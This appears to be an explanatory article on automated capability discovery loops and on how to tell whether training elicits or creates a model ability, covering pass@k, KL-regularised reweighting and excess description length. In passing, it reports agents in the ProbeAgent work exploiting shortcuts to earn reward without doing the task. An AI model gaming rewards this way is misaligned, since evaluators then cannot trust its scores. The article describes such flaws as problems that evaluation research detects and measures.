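# Whether self-directed capability discovery also amplifies the capabilities it finds

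## How a model is used to search for its own abilities

Automated capability discovery evaluates an AI model using tests invented by a model rather than a person. Developers usually learn what a new model can do from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and from people trying things out. Both methods cover only what somebody thought to ask. In a self-exploration loop, a model proposes tasks, a model attempts them, and the results shape the next proposals, so the search can run for thousands of rounds without anyone writing a question. Researchers built these loops to measure capabilities, but a run also produces a record of what the model can do, often with working code for each test, and that record may help people get more out of the model. Amplification here means this second effect, a rise in how reliably, cheaply or widely people can use a capability once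 someone has found it.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad range of data, mostly text from the web, so that it can serve many purposes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude are examples. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After training, the weights stay the same until somebody changes them, and an ordinary conversation does not change them.

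The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, such as instructions, a question and perhaps some worked examples. The model samples each word from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. It therefore makes sense to ask how reliable an ability is, as well as whether it exists.

Fine-tuning is further training, much shorter than the original run, on examples of a particular kind. It changes the model's weights and can damage abilities the model already had. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on 1,024 examples of a new task and then retested it on four other tasks. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly, the model still got 97% right with the smallest training steps they tried and 33% with the largest.

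In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer (for example, whether the code runs or the number matches), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This requires a large supply of tasks that a program can check.

A scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and memory around a model whose weights stay fixed, along with the control code that determines what happens next. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act over many steps.

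### One loop, step by step

The most fully documented case is Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), which Lu, Hu and Clune described in February 2025 in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. In ACD, a "scientist" model proposes and scores tasks that test the abilities of a "subject" model. One model can fill both roles, as GPT-4o did in the main experiment.

The loop starts from an archive of tasks and results, which the researchers seed with trivial entries such as a request to repeat a greeting. In each round, or generation, the scientist receives one earlier entry in full and summaries of others, and is asked for a new task that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.

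It has to write its proposal as a short Python program. The program defines a task family, a set of tasks that test the same skill (always two in ACD). One function holds the data for each task (in the greeting example, "Hello, world!" and "Greetings, universe!"). Another turns the data into instructions for the subject, and a third scores the reply 1 or 0. If only one answer is right, an exact string comparison may be enough. For a short story or a legal argument, the scoring function sends the reply to GPT-4o, which judges whether it meets the instructions.

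The scientist then revises its draft for up to five rounds, which adapts the search to the particular model under test. In each round, it sees the result of running the draft on the subject and looks for coding errors, ambiguous wording, instructions that give away the answer, and ways to score without doing the task. It also adjusts the difficulty based on how easily the subject handled the task.

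A finished proposal still has to pass a novelty filter. The software converts the proposal's description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and finds the five nearest entries in the archive. GPT-4o then judges whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with those entries. It may consider whether the subject succeeded, so a proposal on a familiar topic may be accepted if its result was unexpected.

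The subject makes five attempts, reasoning in writing before each answer, and the threshold for success is 60%. This threshold is fairly low, since an ability can enter the archive as a success and still fail two times in five. That leaves considerable room to make the ability more reliable later.

When the run ends, the software sorts the archive into clusters of similar tasks, and the scientist writes a capability report that explains each cluster and picks out notable successes and failures. Picking out notable results worked less well than the other steps. Crowd workers marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, too many to be useful, and the model's predictions of what people would find surprising did not match the researchers' own view. The researchers chose their examples by hand. They recommend using the method to supplement existing safety and capability tests, not replace them.

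### What the search found, and how far to trust it

In 5,000 generations of testing itself, GPT-4o produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from Sudoku to contract drafting. It succeeded, by automated scoring, on every task in the legal cluster and on 54.8% of those in advanced mathematics. The run cost $450, which Lu and colleagues report as about $0.10 per task created. Only about a quarter of the generations added anything to the archive, so each task kept cost roughly $0.34, which is still very cheap compared with paying people to write tests.

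Around 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end. This suggests that GPT-4o had more abilities left to find, or at least that there were more things it would class as new.

Some of GPT-4o's failures look odd for such a capable model. When asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. GPT-4o and the other two models in the experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Meta's small Llama3-8B, date from 2024. Their particular failures are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, but the procedure is less outdated.

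The researchers checked the scoring with people recruited through a survey platform, who rated 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated judge agreed with these people at an F1 score of 0.86 out of a possible 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that people also passed) and recall (the share of people's passes that the judge also passed). The judge was slightly lenient. A more worrying problem is that its success rate hardly moved as tasks got harder, while the rate people estimated fell steeply. The archive therefore probably overstates what GPT-4o could do on the hardest tasks, which matter most to anyone looking for a dangerous or valuable new ability.

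One of the hand-picked successes has this problem. The task gives front, side and top views of a solid and asks what it is. On a plain reading, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no solid fits both. GPT-4o described a square pyramid, and the paper presents this answer as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

The archive also depends heavily on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over that role and proposed tasks for the same GPT-4o subject, 5,000 generations produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, many of them about quantum-inspired biology or invented languages. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists together.

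### Other ways to search

ACD tries to widen the list of known abilities, whereas active-learning capability evaluation, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tries to evaluate a given list with as few tests as possible. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had a scientist model divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks for them. Their method places each capability on a map where similar skills lie close together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the subject's score at every point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The better of the two versions they tried next tests the capability whose result should most reduce the uncertainty over all the rest. This saves money when a domain has thousands of capabilities, but it cannot find abilities missing from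 the list, which stayed fixed in these experiments.

The more recent *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches only for failures, in agents built from 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. It ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold through 347 generated environments and collected 1,244 failures. Good tests were hard to generate. In 1,451 rounds of test building, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common flaw was a shortcut that let an agent earn the reward without doing the work.

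Huang and colleagues also built new tasks around the suspected cause of a failure, to see whether the same agent would repeat the mistake. Of the 119 explanations they tested this way, 20 met their standard for a recurring behaviour, and in 48 cases the mistake never recurred. ACD has no comparable check, only the two tasks in each family, so a single entry in its archive is rather weak evidence of a general strength or weakness.

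### What changes during a run

In ACD, the archive grows and the tasks adapt, but the subject stays the same. Its weights do not change over 5,000 generations, and its prompt holds only a standard instruction to reason and then answer, followed by the task. The prompt includes nothing from the archive, even when GPT-4o plays both roles, because only the calls in which it proposes tasks include earlier results. If the subject solves some kind of puzzle three times in five early in the run, nothing in the design would raise that rate later. The instruction to reason in writing does help the subject, but it helps equally throughout the run, and this is elicitation (getting a model to show what it can already do) rather than the creation of a new capability.

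*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sakana AI, removes this separation. It extends ACD's task generator and lets the subjects change too, while the scientist stays fixed. The system, AC/DC, starts from at least three fine-tuned versions of one base model. It blends the weights of two parents, adds small random changes, tests the offspring on the growing archive, and keeps those that score well or that differ most from better-scoring models.

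Dai and colleagues measure the result as coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a set gets right. Sets of eight evolved models beat a single much larger model by 10.2% on average, but this comparison favors the sets because the large model had only one try per question. The sets beat one ordinary model with eight tries by an average of 2.0%, and did worse than it in one of the four model families. When a set had to give a single answer, it scored slightly below the large model.

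Still, some of the improvement seems to come from the search for tasks. Letting the tasks evolve with the models gave 3.6% more coverage than evolving the models on a fixed set of synthetic tasks. Dai and colleagues say the gains come mainly from recombining skills the starting models already had. Even so, a loop with much the same design as ACD was now being used to select models as well as describe them.

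ACD does not train models on the tasks they generate, but it suggests that models might one day learn from these challenges, "potentially driving self-improvement in the future". Its code and evaluation logs, including the complete archives, have been released. Adding training would be a small technical step, because a task family already contains instructions and a scoring function, which is most of what reinforcement learning with checkable rewards requires. A training run that also used ACD's automated judge would inherit the judge's leniency.

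A search for abilities can go beyond measuring them and make them more reliable, easier to use or more widely available. Much depends on whether anyone keeps a discovery in a form that a later run, later training or another person can use. A discovery can be kept in three places.

The scaffold is the easiest part to change. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent explores when idle and maintains a skill tree, which it uses as an index of its current capabilities and as data for choosing what to explore next. The underlying model does not need to change.

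A discovery can also be stored in the model's weights, usually by training on tasks or solutions found by a search. The model then keeps whatever it gains. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without any training and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not been given before. The edited model kept the improvement without a new prompt or scaffold.

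Publishing the archive doesn't change the model's capabilities, but more people learn what it can do and how to ask for it. The tests can also be run on other models. Lu and colleagues ran all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks, unaltered, on Llama3-8B, and because the archive is on GitHub, anyone else can run them on a newer model or train on them.

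## Finding, eliciting and creating a capability

Someone who reads in an archive that a model solved a new kind of puzzle three times in five has found a capability. If they then write a prompt that raises the success rate to nine in ten, they have changed the model's behaviour by eliciting a capability it already had. If they instead use training or software to let the model solve puzzles it previously had no practical way of solving, they have created a capability.

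On any task, a model has some probability of producing each possible answer. Finding a capability improves someone's estimate of those probabilities without changing them. Eliciting a capability raises the probability of a success the model could already reach, through a better prompt, a different way of sampling or a change to the weights. Creating a capability enables a success the model could not reach before.

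Whether a capability has been found depends on who is looking, since a developer can know about a capability that its customers have never noticed. Training can also strengthen a capability that nobody has found. Elicitation and creation are harder to tell apart, because both definitions depend on what "reach" means.

### Reach and repeated attempts

Researchers usually measure reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

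pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex had a 0.5% success rate on one problem, which was to undo a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. At that rate, 100 attempts would include at least one success about 39% of the time.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it needs n to be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate is possible with fewer attempts, so an unbiased estimate of what a model can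 do in 10,000 tries requires at least 10,000 attempts.

An average over many questions can be a misleading guide to what more attempts would achieve. A model that averages 1% on 100 questions might have a 1% chance on each, so 100 attempts per question would solve about 63 of them. Or it might always solve one question and never the others, so more attempts would not solve any more.

Pass@k also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that somebody can pick out the right one. A later version of Codex solved 37.7% of the test problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the problem's own tests to choose an attempt, but 44.5% when they chose the one whose words had the highest average probability under the model. An ability that shows up once in 100 attempts is therefore much less useful to someone who can't check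 the answers.

### How reweighting works

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of elicitation through training. They consider a training procedure that tries to collect as much reward as possible while staying close to the base model. It pays a penalty for moving away, equal to a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The distribution that strikes the best balance is

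q(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p0(y|x) is the base model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, R(x,y) is the reward for that answer, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and it grows faster when β is smaller. A rare answer therefore needs a higher reward than a common one to become equally likely, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

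Z(x) cancels out of the odds of answer a against answer b. Training multiplies these odds by exp((R(x,a) − R(x,b))/β), so a rare answer becomes more likely than a common one if its reward is sufficiently higher.

Suppose the base model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.2. The probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one grows by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The odds of success rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, a success rate of 60%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the general formula for this kind of reward, in which a starting success rate p becomes p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

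Before training, the model needed 100 attempts to have a 63% chance of at least one success. After training, it had nearly the same chance on a single attempt and a 99% chance of at least one success in five. The average number of attempts needed for a success fell from 100 to fewer than two.

The model gives the same correct answers as before, in the same proportions to one another, but more often, so no new capability has been created. Yet the capability costs about a sixtieth as much to use, and a person who can't check the answers can now get some value from it. Elicitation alone can therefore amplify a capability, and a change of this size may well matter more to users than a new but unreliable capability.

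The formula gives these results for other starting points:

| Success rate before | pass@100 before | Success rate after, β = 0.2 | Success rate after, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 69% |

When successes are rare, multiplying the odds of success by 148 gives one attempt about the same chance that 148 attempts had before. This kind of training in effect does a long search once and stores the result in the weights.

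The formula describes an ideal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) comes somewhat closer to practice by analyzing GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for its R1 model. With rewards of 0 or 1, the success rate settles above its starting value. This result still assumes that each round of training finds the best available distribution.

Real models can't represent every distribution, and Dymetman uses a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols to show what may go wrong as a result. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses the last symbol without access to the first, so it cannot reproduce the ideal distribution over all nine. As β shrinks, it ends up writing the same correct sequence 99.6% of the time. This is a problem only for someone who wants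 a variety of correct answers rather than any one of them.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that ideal reweighting can never lower pass@k, for any k. It also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning often lost more solvable questions than they gained when given thousands of attempts at each. In those cases, training must have done something besides the ideal reweighting in the formula.

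### Accessible support and the four regimes

The formula doesn't determine which behaviours a model can produce. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so in a strict sense it can produce almost anything. Li and Liu therefore use the notion of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation shifts probability among the behaviours in this set, while creation changes which behaviours are in it. The set depends on the base model, the sampling method, the checker and the available computing power.

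They sort the effects of training into four regimes. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already shows the behavior fairly reliably, and the training examples include many instances of it. Much training in following instructions, output formats and writing style is of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning then mostly produce the same result, though one may do so more efficiently.

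The worked example is a case of tail reweighting, in which success is rare on one attempt but appears when the model has many. Li and Liu consider this the regime people most easily mistake for creation, because scores can jump. Evidence for tail reweighting would be that the base model can already succeed with a larger sampling budget.

In barrier-crossing discovery, the solution needs a chain of unlikely steps. If there are ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will produce a complete solution about once in 10 billion attempts. But if a checker can recognise each correct step, the model can retry each step until it passes and finish the solution in about 100 single-step attempts. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and interaction with an environment can all help a model complete such a chain.

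A self-exploration loop could do something similar if it kept partial solutions and let later attempts build on them, which Automated Capability Discovery does not do.

The last regime, the unsupported one, covers behaviours to which the base model gives zero probability. The reward has nothing to multiply, so success has to come from new data, a new tool or a different model. Taken literally, this regime is almost empty, since even a 20-digit password the model has never seen has a probability of about 1 in 10^20. Li and Liu point out that strict support is too weak a notion for language models, but then define the regime by a probability of exactly zero. It makes more sense to read it as covering behaviours too improbable for any feasible search to find.

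The name of a training method doesn't show whether it creates a capability or elicits an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning is often described as imitation, yet training on a stronger model's solutions can pass on behaviours the weaker model would hardly ever produce. If reinforcement learning, often described as discovery, stays close to the base model, it may only change how likely existing behaviours are.

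A critic could answer that reinforcement learning does create abilities, since it sometimes finds strategies no human demonstrated. Li and Liu accept such cases but credit the search, tools or interaction that accompanied the reward. This seems right about the formula, but their argument risks becoming true by definition if every new ability is credited to something other than the reward.

### Hard cases

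A single success in 10,000 samples is weak evidence about how often the model succeeds. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The success may also be a false positive, since a checker that wrongly passes one answer in 10,000 could produce the same result.

If the success is real, the behaviour is out of reach for someone with 100 attempts, but someone with 100,000 could probably produce it. For the second person, making the behaviour reliable would be elicitation.

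Reinforcement learning can work even when a model starts with very few successes. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models to carry out two simple operations on strings of digits, then used reinforcement learning to get them to combine the operations. Before this second stage, one of the models, Gemma-3-1B, had solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Afterward, it solved the test problems 48% of the time on average. Two other models with the same preparation stayed at zero.

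Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that has failed all 8,192 attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. With β at 0.1, ideal reweighting would raise that rate to 89%. So if a model fails thousands of times before training and usually succeeds afterwards, this doesn't prove that the training created the ability.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that a model with a code interpreter can reach answers that the same model can't reach in practice using text alone. The proof uses an idealised hash function, which turns an input into an m-bit string that looks random. A model that can run the function gets the string at once, while a model that can only write text has to guess it, with a 1 in 2^m chance of being right.

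They make a more practical argument based on length. A program that checks ten million numbers is a few dozen tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), but checking the numbers one by one in prose would take more text than any model can process at once.

Lin and Xu also compared the tool-using and text-only models on 512 very hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by the text-only model. They describe only the tool-using model in this comparison as trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from training rather than the interpreter.

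Whether a tool elicits or creates a capability depends on the system being evaluated. If a model can already write a program, giving it an interpreter to run the program elicits that skill. But the model and interpreter together can do what the model alone could not, so for the combined system the capability is created. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone making a claim about capabilities should specify which system they mean. For most practical purposes, it should be the system people will use.

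Some successes are luck. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and 16 guesses will include a right answer 99% of the time. Having more possible answers doesn't do much to rule out luck when there are thousands of attempts. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a random guesser with 8,192 attempts would get the right answer at least once 99.97% of the time.

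Wu and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model that many attempts at the 2024 contest, and it solved 93.3% of the questions. It also got about 31% right on a single attempt, which it could not have done by guessing, so a large part of its ability is real. Some of the extra successes may still be lucky guesses.

Reweighting doesn't separate luck from skill either. At β = 0.2, it would raise the 25% guesser's accuracy on those same questions to 98%, because the formula applies to each question separately and raises the probability of whichever option is correct. The model could already choose option C, and training made it do so more often. On new questions, its score would fall back to about 25%. Besides testing on new questions, evaluators can read a random sample of the successful attempts, as Qu recommends, and report how many reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

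A prompt can also supply most of the solution. Qu proposes measuring this with a handoff curve. The evaluator gives the model the first few steps of a verified solution, records how often it completes the rest, and repeats this with more or fewer steps. If a model never succeeds unaided but succeeds 90% of the time when given the first eight of ten steps, the prompt has elicited an ability to finish such solutions, but most of the solution came from whoever wrote the prompt.

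An instruction to reason before answering is different because it contains no information about the particular task. Prompts that explain a general method fall between these two cases. The method can be new to the model and is useful for other problems, whereas eight steps of one solution help only with that problem. For fine-tuning, excess description length (EDL) is an attempt to measure, in bits, how much generalizable information the model learned.

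### Objections to the distinction

Li and Liu borrow much of their language from physics. They call the quantity that training minimises a free energy, and describe common behaviours as basins and hard-to-reach ones as lying behind barriers. They say that they use these words as shorthand, and that the objective has the mathematical form of a free energy. This is their reply to sceptics who may call the language only metaphor because a language model is not a physical system in equilibrium.

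This reply succeeds for the formula, since Wu and colleagues derive the same reweighting without any physics. Li and Liu contradict themselves once, calling β the counterpart of temperature in one place and of inverse temperature in another. Temperature is the right comparison, because a larger β keeps the probabilities more spread out, but the mistake doesn't affect any result.

The reply is less convincing for barriers. The formula deals only with complete answers, so it treats a ten-step solution with a 1-in-10-billion chance as a very rare answer and doesn't distinguish a barrier from a long tail. The distinction is still useful, but it needs separate evidence, such as showing that checking the intermediate steps made the solution much easier to find.

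Another objection is that whether training seems to elicit a capability or create it depends on how many attempts the models get. In Wu and colleagues' results on a set of dice problems, the base model solved none with four attempts per problem, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 82%, which makes the training look like creation. But the base model solved them all with 8,192 attempts, which makes the same training look like elicitation.

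Li and Liu accept that reach is relative, and conclude that people who claim a new capability should specify the mechanism behind the gain. This is a good reply, since a relative measure is still informative if everyone states what it is relative to. But people also need to state how many attempts were allowed, and Li and Liu don't suggest a number. A sensible choice would be the number that whoever might use the capability could make, which could be ten for a private person and millions for a large company.

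The most serious objection is that there is no single agreed way to measure accessible support. Li and Liu concede this and say they intend the concept as a diagnostic aid, not a new formal object. This defence is weak, because people who disagree about a diagnosis need some test to settle it.

Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible if the model's success rate on it exceeds a chosen threshold. This test reveals a conflict in Li and Liu's definitions. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a question that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts is inaccessible. Reweighting with β at 0.2 raises the rate to 1.5%, which is above the threshold. This is elicitation by its mechanism, but it also enlarges the accessible set, which is how Li and Liu define creation.

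One solution is to apply the training budget in their definition and count a capability as accessible if a modest amount of training could bring it out. But if the budget were a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point, it would exclude very little. Dymetman shows that making a behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of −ln p, where p is the model's initial probability of producing it. This is 4.6 for a 1% success rate and 23 for a rate of 1 in 10 billion. In theory, a KL penalty coefficient β of about 0.043 would raise the 1-in-10-billion rate to 60%.

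Training can only reward a success that has occurred, and a run of a million attempts will almost certainly not produce a success that has a 1-in-10-billion chance per attempt. A workable rule is therefore to call a gain elicitation if the base model would probably have succeeded at least once in as many attempts as the training run made, and creation otherwise.

The rule makes the distinction testable, but it cannot be used to predict what reinforcement learning can do. The formula treats every question separately, while training a real network on one question also changes how it answers others. Gemma's few successes on training problems carried over to test problems where it had previously had none. In principle, practising on easier problems could enable a model to solve one it would never have solved by sampling, but researchers still disagree about how often this happens.

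## Measuring whether an ability was already there

Sampling a base model thousands of times can show that it already had an ability, but this reveals little about abilities too rare to appear in the sample. Another approach is to measure how much the model has to learn during fine-tuning. A few examples should be enough to show a model when to use an ability it already has, while a model without the ability has to learn much more. Test scores can't separate these cases, because a model that has an ability but doesn't show it may have the same scores before and after training as a model that started without it.

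*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses excess description length (EDL) to measure, in bits, how much information the model takes in.

### How EDL works

Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible, so she compresses each one using the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. This number of bits is also the model's loss on that example, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. After each answer, Alice and Bob both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits.

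The total length of Alice's message is the sum of the losses on all the examples, each measured before the model trains on it. Later passes over the same examples add nothing, since Alice has to send each answer only once.

Some of this cost would remain even after training, because the finished model still can't predict new answers perfectly. If its average loss on new examples (its test loss) is L, then n new answers would cost about n × L bits. EDL is the difference between the two:

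EDL = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n × L

A model might have losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits on five examples, and a final test loss of 0.2 bits. Its losses total 3.2 bits, and five new answers at the final test loss would total 1.0 bit, so EDL is the difference, 2.2 bits. The first example accounts for 1.8 of those bits and the second for 0.3, so the model got nearly everything useful from the first two answers.

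Suppose another model's losses fall slowly, from 2.0 to 1.9, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.0, before it reaches the same final test loss of 0.2. These losses add up to 8.0 bits, which makes EDL 7.0 bits. Both models started and finished at the same level, but the second took in more than three times as much information.

In practice, researchers repeat the training with datasets of different sizes and divide EDL by the number of examples. The invented losses can illustrate the pattern if each model's next loss stands in for its test loss after one to four examples:

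| Examples used | EDL per example, fast decline | EDL per example, slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 2 | 0.95 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 3 | 0.73 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 0.55 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 5 | 0.44 bits | 1.40 bits |

Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in the average as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. The average falls in elicitation because later examples mostly repeat information from earlier ones. It can rise in teaching because a new ability often has many parts, and the model can't do well on new questions until it has seen most of those parts.

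Their toy model of this has separate concepts, each of which the model learns the first time it sees an example. With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, the average is 0.05 bits after 10 examples and 0.26 after 100. It peaks at 0.30 after about 179, when the model has seen examples of roughly 83 concepts, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. Someone who tried only large datasets would therefore see the average falling and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

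The losses can also decline slowly because the training steps were too small. Donoway and colleagues point out that cutting the step size to a tenth will generally raise the total loss over training for the same model and data, so EDL values are comparable only if the training procedure is the same.

### Ways to misread it

EDL is zero or more on average if the training and test examples are all drawn independently from the same source and no training step makes the model worse, on average, on new examples. A single run can still come out slightly negative by chance, and overtraining can push EDL well below zero. If the first model above had memorised its five examples and its test loss had risen to 1.0, its EDL would be 3.2 − 5.0 = −1.8 bits, a sign that training had damaged its predictions.

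Random labels are a useful check because they give an EDL of about zero. If a question has four options and the "right" one is random, a model can do no better than give each option a 25% chance, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode. A hundred such answers take 200 bits, and a hundred new ones would take the same, because even if the model memorised the first hundred, that wouldn't help it predict the rest.

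Format learning is more troublesome. If every answer has to begin "The answer is", a model learns that wording within a few examples, and its loss drops quickly whether or not it can work out the answer. EDL per example can then fall at first, as it does when training elicits an existing ability, and rise only later, when the model starts to learn the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

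The measurement also depends on which questions are in the test. A rule that saves 10 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits, so a narrow ability would barely change the result of a broad test, even if the ability was important.

### Small amounts of data, small changes to the weights

An example can have a large effect if it shows the model which task to do. "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably get the reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may settle which is wanted. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information on average, but a surprising one can carry more. Suppose there are eight equally likely ways to read a task, and seven of them predict the answer "no". A "yes" then carries 3 bits and rules out those seven readings.

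Experiments with real models suggest that this happens often. *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured EDL for several model families on tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. When the ability was already present, a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock much of the model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

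This comparison would be circular if low EDL were the only evidence that a model already had an ability. Donoway and colleagues also ran controlled experiments in which they changed what the model knew beforehand, and they describe one in their preview of a companion set of experiments. Teaching a model a skill first, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, made a later task look like elicitation and cut the information it needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is the best evidence for the method because the researchers knew which models had the skill.

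Other researchers have limited how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, trained only a randomly chosen subset of the parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands.

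A hundred 16-bit parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. It is hard to see how a change that small could contain a method for solving problems, so most of the method must already have been in the model.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. But the paper also reports that other researchers measured 88.2% for the model without this training. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from answering in the way the test expected.

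The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may only have had to learn a different style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and they note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also note that Meta's Llama models required about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

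With the same 13 parameters, supervised training on example solutions got the model to only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues argue that a demonstration mixes the useful part of a solution with incidental wording, and the model can't tell them apart. A reward, by contrast, depends only on whether the answer was right.

That may also be why reinforcement learning can work with very little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one problem could match training on thousands, and concludes that the reasoning ability was already in the base model. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces the solutions itself, so training on one problem is different from training on one demonstration.

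EDL can't yet measure such cases, because Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised fine-tuning. Task complexity covers more methods. It is the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) count everything the program has to contain, whether a compressed prompt, a set of training examples or a file of new weights. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. The pretrained models in their experiments scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without such a program.

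These figures are upper bounds, since there might be a shorter program that nobody has found. The last few points of performance can also require a much longer program. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, over a thousand times the length of the program for the larger model. After the developer trained it further, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. That training included GSM8K problems, which may explain part of the change.

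### The size of the model

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, also from NeurIPS 2025, gives the clearest reason not to generalize from these results. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on written reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Twenty-nine examples were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion models gained little or got worse.

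A larger model has more parameters to train, so it might have had more capacity to learn. To test this, the researchers trained an add-on to the 32-billion-parameter model with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and performance still improved substantially. They conclude that the larger model may already have had part of the ability.

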